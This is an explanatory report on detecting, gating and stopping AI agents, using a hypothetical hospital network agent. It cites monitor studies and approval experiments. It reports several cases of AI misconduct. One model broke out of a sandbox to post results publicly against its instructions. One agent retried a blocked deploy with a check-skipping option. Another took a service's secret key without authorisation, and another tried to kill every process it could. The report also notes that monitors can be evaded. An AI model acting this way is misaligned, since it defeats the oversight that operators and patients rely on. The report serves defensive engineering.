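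The Australian Signals Directorate recommends rules or baselines that can trigger alerts or pauses, but warns that an intruder with a stolen agent identity can evade detection tools tuned to normal behaviour. A baseline also includes any faulty behaviour that occurred while the software was learning what was normal. If the agent had been editing the wrong ward's firewall since its first day, the software would treat those edits as normal.

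A second AI model can read an agent's actions and judge them against the task. It could detect, without a specific rule, that the fault report concerns Ward 4 while the tool call names the Ward 6 gateway. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the company's tests of its flagship model, describes a similar fault. In a simulated task, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages as that service. A rule might permit both steps for an authorised repair, so the monitor had to detect that nobody in the conversation had authorised them.

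A model-based monitor is slower and more expensive than a rule, and it can make the same mistake as the agent. If the hospital's device list wrongly places the Ward 6 gateway in Ward 4, a monitor that uses the same list will approve the change. Text planted in a fault report to mislead the agent may also mislead the monitor. Using a different model for the monitor reduces the risk of shared weaknesses, but it doesn't help when both rely on the same incorrect list.

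Independent measurement checks the outside system rather than the agent. A small program on its own machine could send a test message from each ward's pump network to the pharmacy system every minute. If Ward 6 lost its connection, an alarm would sound within about a minute, whether the cause was a misreading, a wrong device list or a stolen password. In the example above, this would replace the 40-minute wait for a nurse to ring.

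This kind of monitor covers only what the operator has chosen to measure. If a firewall rule let too much traffic through, every test message would still arrive. To find that fault, the hospital needs a second program that attempts connections the firewall should refuse. The monitor also detects harm only after it has begun and does not identify what caused it, so the officer still has to compare the time of the failure with the agent's log.

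Baselines and model-based monitors usually depend on the agent's own records. *The Observability Gap in AI Agents*, from Partnership on AI, found that current agent frameworks do not consistently generate the records operators need for monitoring. Measuring the pumps' connection does not require those records, which is a good reason to set up that measurement first.

### Why most alarms are false

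Harmful actions are rare, so even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose the hospital agent takes 1,000,000 actions, about 35 days' work at 20 a minute, and 10 of them are harmful. The monitor catches 95% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. On average, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms and fewer than 10 correct ones.

True alarms = 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

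False alarms = 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

Share of alarms that are true = 9.5 / (9.5 + 1,000) ≈ 0.9%

The duty officer would get about 29 false alarms a day and a true one every three or four days. At 4 minutes each, the false alarms would take up nearly two hours of her day. She would also learn to expect alarms to be false, which would increase the t_decide part of exposure. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026), which studies the false alarms of agent safety monitors, cites earlier research finding that repeated false warnings can erode trust and make people less willing to respond to the next one.

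OpenAI's monitor rates an agent's behaviour from 0 to 4. A rating of 4 is for actions that form part of a broader plan against the user's wishes. OpenAI reports that the monitor has only given this rating in false positives and artificial tests.

For half of its alarms to be true at the same detection rate, the hospital's monitor could flag only about one in 105,000 harmless actions, roughly a hundredth of its current rate. A less sensitive monitor would raise fewer false alarms but miss more harmful actions.

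A second check on each alarm is usually more practical. The first check has to be fast and use little compute because it covers every action, while the second can take longer because it covers only the 1,000 or so that raise an alarm. OpenAI uses this design to look for dangerous biological and cyber content in conversations. Fast classifiers scan everything, and a slower reasoning model examines what they flag. Suppose the hospital's second check keeps 95% of true alarms and only 5% of false ones. The officer then gets about 50 false alarms in 35 days, or about three every two days.

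Narrowing the agent's task can help as much. If an agent may only change ward firewalls, the hospital can describe almost all of its normal work: one rule at a time, on the ward in the fault report, between approved types of device. With less legitimate variety to mistake for a fault, the false-alarm rate might fall to 0.01%. These rates are invented, but they show how the two measures combine:

| Arrangement | False alarms in 35 days | True alarms | Share true |
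|---|---|---|---|
| One check, broad task | 1,000 | 9.5 | 0.9% |
| Two checks, broad task | 50 | 9.0 | 15% |
| One check, narrow task | 100 | 9.5 | 9% |
| Two checks, narrow task | 5 | 9.0 | 64% |

The table assumes the same 10 harmful actions in every row, but a narrower task should also make some of them impossible. If only two remained, the ward would be safer, yet a smaller share of alarms would be true. That share is therefore a poor measure of safety on its own.

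The second check also has to add new information. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* finds that false and genuine alarms overlap when ranked by the first monitor's own score, so dismissing the lowest-scoring alarms can discard genuine ones. It also warns that the safe runs a monitor accepts may not resemble the safe runs it wrongly flags, so training a second check only on accepted runs may do little to help it recognise false alarms. In the hospital, the pump test would be a better second check because it does not depend on the agent's records.

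Each extra check dismisses some true alarms. With a 95% detection rate, the chance of missing at least one of ten harmful actions is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If a second check also passes 95% of true alarms, overall detection falls to about 90% and that chance rises to 64%, assuming independent errors. The hospital should therefore reserve a direct alarm, with no second check, for a few conditions such as lost contact with patient monitors.

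### Monitoring whole sequences

A monitor that judges each action separately can miss harm that builds up over many steps. The hospital's policy does not require approval for a change to a single rule within one ward. Forty such changes could each pass inspection and together open a path from the visitors' wireless network to the infusion pumps.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model, designed to work unsupervised for very long periods, that did things during limited use by staff that earlier tests had not revealed. In one case, it was told to post the results of a programming benchmark only on the company's internal Slack, but the benchmark's own instructions were to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Earlier models had given up when blocked by the sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain them. This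 model spent about an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, then posted the results on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants had already copied the method, and six later record entries cited it.

OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions for signs that the agent is bypassing a user's restriction or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews the work and can let the session continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI also trained the model to remember its instructions better over long tasks, because it had found that forgetting them was one cause of the problems.

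To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low-severity. It did not publish the number of tasks, the detection rate or the false-alarm rate. The replays could also differ from the original runs, because the model's choices are partly random and OpenAI could not perfectly reconstruct every environment. The company restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

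A hospital might disagree with those severity ratings. In one of the missed cases, after its commands had stopped responding, the model tried to kill every process it had permission to kill on that machine, but the order timed out before it took effect. OpenAI rated the incident low severity, which may be reasonable for a research machine. The same attempt would be an emergency on a server that carries heart readings. An operator therefore needs to check a supplier's severity scale against its own equipment before adopting it.

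Reading whole sequences also takes time. If a monitor rereads everything at every step, its workload grows as quickly as the size of a log that stores the full context each time. Checking once every 50 actions would take less computation, but at 20 actions a minute it could add two and a half minutes to t_detect.

OpenAI has since extended a similar monitor to outside customers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that it covers all tool use in the external release of Astra and requires significant computing power. The monitor runs alongside the agent and can pause or end a conversation when it detects a serious problem, but according to the OpenAI system card, harmful actions can occur before it intervenes.

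Monitoring coverage depends on how the customer connects to the model. Some requests through OpenAI's Responses interface carry no lasting conversation identifier. The monitor can still raise an alert about any of these requests, but it cannot link them into a sequence or pause the conversation automatically. A hospital could therefore buy a monitored model and still lose sequence monitoring because of how its software supplier connects to it.

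### Monitoring written reasoning

A monitor can also read an agent's written reasoning for signs of a fault. For example, an agent might write that it has no permission to use a key, then use the key shortly afterwards. Because the reasoning may leave out what led to an action, someone has to measure how useful it is for monitoring each model.

For Astra, OpenAI compared three monitors. One saw only the written reasoning, one saw only the actions and their results, and the third saw everything. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, acted as the monitor and answered questions about Astra's behaviour, such as whether it had cheated on a programming task. The score combined two rates:

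score = (share of true cases caught) × (share of innocent cases cleared)

A monitor that flags everything scores 0, because it clears no harmless cases. But the score does not depend on how rare harm is. The hospital's monitor would score 0.95 × 0.999, or about 0.95, and still produce 29 false alarms a day.

Monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than the one limited to actions. But Astra's reasoning was less useful to monitors than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's at most reasoning lengths, and the monitor that saw everything also generally did worse on Astra. OpenAI attributes most of the decline to Astra's shorter reasoning, which often left out evidence a monitor needed and was sometimes almost empty. The gap narrowed when Astra wrote more reasoning. The monitor limited to actions did better on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol, though OpenAI's review found that some of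 this gain came from quirks in the tests.

The UK's AI Security Institute also tested Astra, and its results suggest one reason. Without writing any reasoning, Astra solved competition mathematics problems with a time horizon of 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model with a 30.9-minute horizon solves half of the problems that take a person that long. The institute cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. Still, a model that can solve more without writing out its reasoning leaves less for a monitor to read. A capable model may also evade a monitor, as Astra sometimes did in tests that instructed it to.

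This makes one of OpenAI's more reassuring results harder to interpret. The company took 54,218 of its staff's past programming tasks and had each model produce a new final turn in a simulated workspace. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 tasks for Astra (0.063%) and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol (0.135%). These counts exclude any cases the monitor missed. The monitor judged misbehaviour from the models' written reasoning, so Astra might have received fewer flags partly because it wrote less down.

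Other evidence suggests that Astra's behaviour did improve. OpenAI measured outcomes in simulated office work and found that 3.4% of Astra's runs ended in an unwanted result, such as an unauthorised payment, compared with 18.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Those runs left out each model's standard instructions about when to ask for confirmation; with the instructions, the figures were 3.0% and 8.0%. The halving of serious flags therefore plausibly reflects better behaviour, but the monitor's count alone is not enough to show this.

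OpenAI argues that Astra's better behaviour justifies its release despite the loss of monitorability. *Astra is hard to monitor*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, praises the company's candour but says that OpenAI seems to downplay the size of that loss. Some outside experts worry more about later models. Astra uses a looped Transformer, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly before producing text, and these experts feared that other companies would copy and extend the technique until no one could read a model's reasoning (Fortune, 2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning open to monitoring.

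The hospital agent's most dangerous faults should still be visible in its actions, without access to its reasoning. A dropped firewall rule, for example, cuts off the pumps whether the agent dropped it deliberately or by mistake. OpenAI's tests indicate that a monitor that sees only actions could flag many highly destructive ones, but that subtler problems, such as deliberately poor work, are hard to distinguish from honest mistakes.

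The hospital may not have the agent's full reasoning to monitor. Customers often receive a summary instead of the original text, and in the AI Security Institute's tests, up to 80% of the summaries were missing on long simulated cyber tasks. An alarm that depends on these summaries could stop working during a shift, so the software should report a missing summary as a gap in monitoring, not as a clean result.

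## Approval before actions that cannot be undone

If the hospital agent reboots the patient-monitoring server at the wrong moment, an alarm a minute later cannot prevent the harm. Such actions need an approval gate, which blocks them until an authorised person or an independent check allows them. The hospital can put the gate on its tool gateway, which already handles every tool call and holds the passwords the agent would need to bypass it.

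### How a gate handles one action

When the agent requests a tool call, the gate first classifies it. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends classifying agents' actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. For the hospital, that means asking what a mistake would do to patients, how often the agent makes that kind of mistake, and whether anyone could repair the result. The gate then applies the treatment that the hospital has chosen:

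| Requested action | If it goes wrong | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Read a fault report | Nothing changes | Run at once |
| Change one firewall rule on one ward | Pumps lose contact until someone restores the rule | Simulate, then run |
| Order a standard valve | A return fee | Delay for an hour, during which the stores team can cancel |
| Patch the equipment-records server | Lost records if no snapshot exists | Hold for one approver |
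| Reboot the patient-monitoring server | Nurses miss a change in a patient's heart rhythm | Hold for two approvers |

The gate simulates a firewall change by applying it to a copy of the settings and testing whether the pumps can still reach the pharmacy and the visitors' network still can't. The reboot needs two approvers because the duty network officer knows whether the server needs restarting, and the nurse in charge knows whether someone is watching each bed.

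The directorate suggests that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. As with monitors, a second agent adds little if it relies on the same device list as the first.

A gate can do more than allow or refuse a request. Tallam lists six other responses, including narrowing the agent's permissions and modifying its request. If the agent tries to open every port on the Ward 4 firewall, the gate could reduce the request to port 8443. It should then classify the modified request, because nobody has checked that version.

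An approval should cover one exact action for a limited time. The gate can store a hash of the tool call, the version of the settings it will change and an expiry time. Just before running the call, it can check that the call and the settings version still match and that the approval has not expired. Suppose both approvers agree to a reboot at 02:00, with a nurse at every bed, but the agent is busy until 02:40. By then the nurses have left the bedsides, and the reboot has become dangerous. An approval that expired at 02:05 would force the agent to ask again.

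### Who decides which actions need approval

The directorate says that system designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when the agent needs human approval. An agent that mistakes the patient-monitoring server for an idle print server will both propose the reboot and rate it harmless. Text planted in a fault report could also cause an agent to rate a dangerous action as routine.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from the company's incident log. In one, a check blocked an agent's attempt to deploy software, and the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check. In another, a user asked an agent to cancel "my job", and it tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have been someone else's.

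An agent can still usefully ask for help more often than the rules require. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The hospital can let its agent add requests for approval, as long as the agent cannot remove any that the rules require.

### Scoring reversibility before an action runs

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, built a gate that looks for a way to undo each action before allowing it. A person first writes down how each tool's effects can be reversed and assigns a weight *w* between 0 and 1 for confidence in that entry. The gate then checks these entries against the current state of the system. There are five tiers, shown here with invented values for the hospital:

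| Tier | Score | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Has an exact inverse | *w* | Change a firewall rule: 1.00 |
| Reversible under a condition | *w* if the condition holds now, otherwise 0 | Patch a server that has a snapshot: 0.99 |
| Compensable | *w* × (1 − loss) | Order a valve, with *w* = 0.95 and a loss of 0.10 for the return fee: 0.855 |
| Irreversibly uses something up | 0 | Delete the only copy of a record: 0 |
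| Has an effect outside the system | 0 | Reboot the patient-monitoring server: 0 |

To undo several actions, the gate needs a sequence of reversing steps, and the sequence gets the score of its weakest step:

φ(sequence) = min(φ₁, φ₂, …, φₙ)

POLAR blocks anything that scores below 0.80. A plan to change a firewall rule and order a valve scores 0.855 and passes, but adding the reboot reduces the score to 0. Using the lowest step score is sensible because an average would let many harmless steps hide an irreversible one. The score measures only how recoverable an action is, so a firewall change that exposes every infusion pump to the visitors' network could still score 1.00.

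Kang and colleagues tested the gate with six models on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. They attempted 150 runs for each combination of model, business and safety method, and measured mean task reward, a score for completing tasks correctly. On airline tasks, POLAR raised the score by 0.11 to 0.18 for four models and lowered it for the two that had done best without a gate. It improved the score in only eight of the 18 pairs of model and business. The largest drop was in the shop, where one model's score fell from 0.455 to 0.213. The gate often blocked returns and exchanges there, which customers may legitimately want.

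A further test weakens the case that the scoring produced the airline gains. Kang and colleagues restricted the gate to actions with an exact inverse. The airline's list contained none, so the gate blocked almost every change. Reward still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full method in the same set of tests. Refusing nearly everything worked about as well as searching for a way to undo each action. Task reward also doesn't measure prevented harm, and nobody had labelled the blocked actions as harmful or harmless. *POLAR* offers a clear way to record why a gate refused an action, but no evidence yet that the gate makes an agent safer.

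### Harmless steps with an irreversible result

Over four days, the hospital agent deals with three problems on the server that stores equipment records:

- On Monday morning the server is slow, so the agent pauses its nightly snapshots.
- On Monday afternoon the disk is nearly full, so the agent reduces the time the server keeps snapshots from 30 days to 2.
- On Thursday the agent installs a patch that converts the records to a new format, and the conversion corrupts them.

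Anyone can reverse the two settings changes made on Monday, and a snapshot can normally be used to undo a patch. But the server deleted its last snapshot on Wednesday, so the patch on Thursday ruined the only copy. The agent never issued a delete command, and no single trace contains all three steps because they belonged to separate tasks.

*POLAR*'s conditional tier could have caught this. If the patch's score had been set to depend on whether a snapshot existed, it would have fallen from 0.99 to 0 by Thursday, and the agent could have taken a new snapshot before applying the patch. A fixed label marking the patch as one that could be undone would have let it through.

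*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor for sequences of this kind. In its example, an agent is allowed to send an auditor only summary totals from a set of invoices, but it copies the full invoice rows into a report and asks to send that. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, but the file's contents are not. The monitor records which files and data each new file came from, and compares the combined effect of the next action and those before it with the user's original instructions. If it lacks the records to judge, it returns "unknown" instead of "allowed".

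As an automatic gate, the monitor reduced the number of runs with a forbidden effect from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one small model, and from 58 to 7 for another. Each model also completed four fewer legitimate tasks out of 120. Without the monitor's memory of earlier steps, detection of violations that built up over several steps fell from 86% to 20%. Incomplete records reduced detection to 64%, and blocking every "unknown" then cut completion of legitimate tasks to 77%. These were scripted attacks in a test environment, so the rates may not hold in a hospital, where many tools keep poor records.

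### How well people approve

Claude Code asks for approval by default before it runs commands or changes files, and Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of these requests. Users aren't necessarily being careless, since most of the requests may deserve approval. But many users stop reviewing individual requests. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions.

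Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in. In its business customers' agents, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks appeared to have some human involvement, compared with 67% on complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because the model that classified the calls sometimes labelled them as having human involvement when they had none.

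In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions were planted to go beyond what the user had asked for, to test whether people would refuse them. Participants who had to approve every action allowed 40% of those seven, and about a third of these participants let the assistant permanently delete an old timesheet. They spent an average of 142 seconds on all 18 decisions, or about 8 seconds each.

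Another group in Yan's study first wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which postponed the decision, and then approved 67% of the unrequested actions that came back to them. Overall, the share of unrequested actions they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than among people without rules. The comparison is imperfect because some participants joined the group later without random assignment, and some of the unrequested actions, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, were arguably helpful. An operator who marks every tool "ask" still leaves all the difficult decisions to whoever is on duty.

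Approval fatigue, the decline in attention as requests pile up, is one explanation for such results. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue, so software should not treat them as a lasting preference.

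Automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated suggestion over contrary evidence, affects even people who are paying attention. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. When a later suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. An approver who has seen months of sound requests from the hospital agent would have even more reason to trust the next one.

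People are also less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so takes extra work, according to an experiment with 2,784 participants cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, likewise reports that people defer more to AI output that is harder to verify.

Other evidence suggests that experts doing their own work are less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that many studies showing this bias had used paid online workers with no stake in the task. Studies of experts on realistic tasks found much weaker bias or none. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, doctors' notes looked much the same whether or not a chatbot had prepared the consultation. This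 is some evidence that doctors don't copy the chatbot's output wholesale, but it does not show whether they would catch a wrong suggestion. These findings give the hospital a reason to choose approvers who could do the task themselves.

### What an approver needs to see, and for how long

Better information makes a large difference. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers make 960 decisions on agents' requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four screens:

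| Screen | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Details, user's instructions and full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, organised around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing people the facts. Organising the facts may have helped further, but with 20 people per screen the difference could be chance. The difference disappeared for violations that depended on a chain of several steps, where people using each of the two fullest screens approved 7 of 30 forbidden requests. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of all forbidden requests. Half of the requests they saw were forbidden, and a duty officer who sees one forbidden request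 a month would probably be less alert.

The best screen followed four principles, which the hospital could apply to Thursday's patch:

- Quote the original instruction: "Never patch a records server without a working snapshot."
- Name the exact action, taken from the gateway's record and not from the agent's description: install this patch on this server.
- State the combined effect: the patch will rewrite every equipment record, and no snapshot exists to restore them from.
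- Link to the evidence: Monday's two settings changes and the server's empty list of snapshots.

Salerno and colleagues also recommend stating clearly whether an action is reversible. If a prompt shows only a command, the approver has to work this out herself. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a routine-looking command to run a setup script. Approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

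The volunteers needed about half a minute to read a prepared summary. Approving a reboot takes longer, because someone has to phone the ward and confirm that a nurse is at each bed. The hospital should base the time limit on the slowest check the approver has to make, and treat an unanswered request as refused.

A second approver should help, but probably by less than if the two made errors independently. Two independent approvers who each miss 24% of bad requests would together miss about 6%. The figure will be closer to 24% if both read the same misleading screen or one assumes that the other has checked.

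### Whether gates cost too much speed

An operator might object that waiting for people removes the speed that made the agent worth using. If every action needed approval, the hospital agent's 20 actions a minute would take 11 minutes to read at 33 seconds each, enough to keep 11 approvers busy. Anthropic argues against requiring approval for every action because it adds friction without necessarily improving safety. The company has a commercial interest because it sells agents, but its users' habits support the point for work that people can inspect and correct afterwards. They don't support it for actions such as a reboot, where interrupting the agent does not help once the action has begun.

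Requiring approval only for irreversible actions slows an agent little if an approver is ready at once. In Anthropic's sample, 0.8% of tool calls were irreversible. If the same share of an agent's actions needs approval and each decision takes 33 seconds, the average delay is 0.008 × 33, or about 0.26 seconds per action. An agent that normally takes 3 seconds per action would take about 9% longer. If the approver takes ten minutes to respond, the average delay rises to 4.8 seconds and the agent falls to 38% of its normal speed, unless it can do other work while it waits.

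If 0.8% of the hospital agent's actions needed approval, there would be 230 requests a day. Reading them would take about two hours, which is enough to cause approval fatigue. The share could well be higher, and at 5% there would be 1,440 requests and more than 13 hours of reading. The hospital could reduce the number by making more actions reversible, for example by adding a second monitoring server that takes over during a reboot.

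A model can also screen requests before they reach a person. In Anthropic's automatic mode for Claude Code, fixed rules allow reading and most edits within a project, and a model screens the rest. The model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to win approval. The software prompts the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in total. The model blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, but it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. Anthropic warns that this mode does not replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

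The reply therefore holds only if the gate recognises nearly all the dangerous actions, including those that are dangerous only because of earlier steps. If it recognised 90% of the 230 irreversible actions a day, 23 a day would run without review. The approvers must also refuse the bad requests they see, which the experiments suggest they often fail to do.

Waiting for approval must also be safe. If the infusion pumps have lost contact with the pharmacy, delaying a repair for ten minutes may do more harm than a slightly wrong firewall rule. The hospital can let the agent make urgent repairs without approval if they can be undone exactly, and give the rest to an on-call engineer.

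## Stopping an agent safely

When the hospital agent began editing the wrong ward's firewall, the duty officer needed a minute to cut off its access. That minute is the t_stop part of exposure, and it assumes the stop works. Suppose she simply ends the process that runs the model. The agent can't choose any new actions, but much of what it started carries on:

- A sub-agent on another machine continues to patch servers.
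- A server's own scheduler holds a reboot that the agent set for 02:00.
- A supplier's queue holds an order for a valve.
- The sub-agent's permission to edit ward firewalls lasts until 18:00.

### Why ending the process is not enough

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) compares the signals that an operator might mistake for proof that an agent has stopped. Some involve tokens, temporary digital keys that a service accepts in place of a password.

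| What the officer sees | What it proves | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| A service accepts the cancellation | The service received the request | The work finishes anyway |
| The process has ended | One program on one machine has stopped | Sub-agents and scheduled jobs carry on |
| The token no longer works | The issuer has withdrawn that token | Tokens derived from it still work, and so do jobs that a service has already accepted |
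| One supplier has no open orders | Nothing is waiting at that supplier | An order on its way from another system arrives later |

An agent's work can continue even when several of these signals suggest it has stopped. In Zhu and Wang's example, an operator gets a successful reply to a cancellation, revokes the original token and sees the process exit. But a queue has already accepted a message, so a remote worker can still act on it. In their tests, an already scheduled job still took effect when the operator only cancelled the task or only withdrew its authority. The job did not take effect when the receiving service also refused anything that relied on the old authority. The tests used no outside providers, so they show how this failure can happen but not how often it does.

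Common agent software has the same weakness. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six open-source frameworks using small programs with no AI model. In each framework, at least one set-up let a tool complete its action after the software had reported the run as cancelled. Usually the tool ran on a separate thread, alongside the rest of the program, and the cancellation never reached it.

Pausing was unreliable too. In the five frameworks that can pause for human approval before an action, the pause stopped only the branch awaiting approval, so another action in the same step could run before the person decided. This happened in 215 of 1,200 runs when Khan connected live AI models to the frameworks. The tasks were designed to make it possible, and on more natural tasks the models usually made changes one at a time.

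Outside services often treat a cancellation as a request they can refuse. Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026) lets a tool server ignore one if the work has finished or cannot be cancelled. In the defence company Anduril's task software, *CancelTask* lets the receiving agent decide whether to cancel once that agent has the task. This is reasonable for work that nobody can safely interrupt, but it means the operator needs a way to stop the agent that doesn't depend on every recipient agreeing.

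### The stopping sequence

The officer should start by blocking new tool calls at the gateway. One setting there can refuse every call from the agent and its sub-agents, whatever the model does next. Khan built a similar gate outside the framework to refuse actions that arrive after a cancellation. It blocked every failure he had measured and added about a millisecond to each change. Such a gate works only if every action has to pass through it, so the hospital keeps its firewall passwords on the gateway.

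The next step is to revoke the agent's credentials, in case it can reach a service some other way. This may not end its access immediately. If an administrator deactivates an application in Microsoft's identity system, it receives no new tokens, but existing tokens work until they expire, according to Microsoft's *Deactivate an app registration*. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Deactivating an Entra ID Application* (2026) says they usually expire within an hour, in which time the hospital agent could take 1,200 actions. Some Microsoft services can end access in near real time when an administrator disables an account, so the hospital should find out which of its services do.

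Amazon Web Services' *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* describes a rule that blocks all actions in sessions already open under a role, a set of permissions that several users can take up. The rule also cuts off every other user with an open session. It doesn't apply to sessions opened later, so an agent that can still take up the role can start again. Giving each agent its own role avoids cutting off other users, but the operator still has to withdraw the agent's right to take it up.

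The officer then has to find the sub-agents and scheduled jobs. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) describes a coordinated shutdown for agents under test that would also suit agents in service. The surrounding software keeps a list of all the work each agent starts, delegates or schedules, and the agent cannot edit this list. To stop an agent, a separate controller goes through the list, cancels tasks, disables schedules and removes saved instructions that could restart the work. If the list is incomplete, the controller may have to interrupt unrelated tasks to be sure of stopping the dangerous ones.

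Some programs start a task when they stop receiving a regular signal from the agent, so the controller has to disable that task before it stops the agent. Stopping an agent is also difficult when it shares a sub-agent with others. For example, a patching sub-agent may work for both the hospital agent and the pharmacy's IT staff. Ending it would interrupt legitimate work, but leaving it running could let it continue under the stopped agent's authority. Zhu and Wang propose keeping it running only if the software can first switch it to a permission that doesn't depend on the stopped agent.

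An engineer has to decide what to do about each half-finished operation individually. Interrupting a patch can leave a server unable to start, so she may do better to let the patch finish or restore a snapshot. If the agent had deleted an old firewall rule but not yet added the new one, she has to choose between restoring the old rule and adding the new one. If an order has had no reply, she has to ask the supplier whether it arrived. Under Zhu and Wang's protocol, the verdict in such cases can be "indeterminate", and a timeout never counts as proof of a stop. If a service sets no expiry and offers no way to query, block or confirm an operation, the verdict stays "indeterminate".

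Stopping an agent can also destroy evidence. The audit log is safe on the gateway, but the agent's context may exist only in its machine's memory and be lost when the process ends. Once the gateway blocks the agent's calls, the officer can freeze the process, copy its memory and then end it. She should also disable the agent's identity instead of deleting it. Microsoft warns that deleting the template behind a group of agents also deletes their identities, which nobody can restore after 30 days.

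After the agent stops, a person or fallback system takes over its work, with a list of unfinished operations and operations whose results are unknown. If a service has to keep running, the handover happens first, as in Lu's design, where a trusted replacement takes over before the agent stops. Afterwards, an independent program checks whether the agent still has running processes, waiting tasks or access. In an emergency, this check should not delay the stop.

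### When "off" is unsafe

A safe state is a condition in which people can leave a system alone without it causing further harm. Turning a system off sometimes achieves this, as with a printer or a stationary robot arm, but not always. The EU's AI Act reflects this by calling for a stop procedure that brings a high-risk system to a halt in a safe state.

An aircraft in flight cannot be made safe by switching it off. If its control software fails, something else has to keep it flying until it lands, so even its safe state is temporary and depends on fuel and weather.

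Whether an infusion pump can be stopped safely depends on the drug and the patient. If a pump delivering a painkiller stops, a nurse often has time to restart it. If the drug is keeping up the blood pressure of a patient in shock, stopping it could kill the patient within minutes, and so could running it much too fast. If software has been adjusting the dose, a better fallback may be the last rate a clinician set, with an alarm to bring someone to the bed.

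A power grid has to match supply with demand continuously. If an operator disconnects a large generator because the agent controlling it has failed, the remaining generators have to make up the difference, and some may shut down to avoid damage. It may be safer to disconnect only the agent, keep the generator at its current output and hand control to the grid's engineers. That output becomes unsafe as demand changes, so the engineers need to be ready to take over.

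The hospital's network keeps running when its agent stops, so stopping the agent is fairly safe as long as the current settings are sound. If the agent has just disconnected the infusion pumps, freezing the settings keeps them disconnected. The safe state for the ward firewalls is therefore the last set of rules that passed the connection tests, provided the devices on the ward have not changed since.

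### Runtime assurance

Runtime assurance is an engineering method for moving a physical machine to a safe state automatically. A complex controller runs the machine until a simple monitor predicts that the machine will cross a safety boundary, and then a simpler, verified controller takes over. The best-known form is the Simplex architecture. The standard practice ASTM F3269 applies this method to aircraft functions that are too complex to verify in the usual way.

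*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a rescue by a run time assurance system in May 2016. A student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The aircraft's collision-avoidance system predicted an impact, rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system took over from a human pilot, but it would work the same way if software had been flying.

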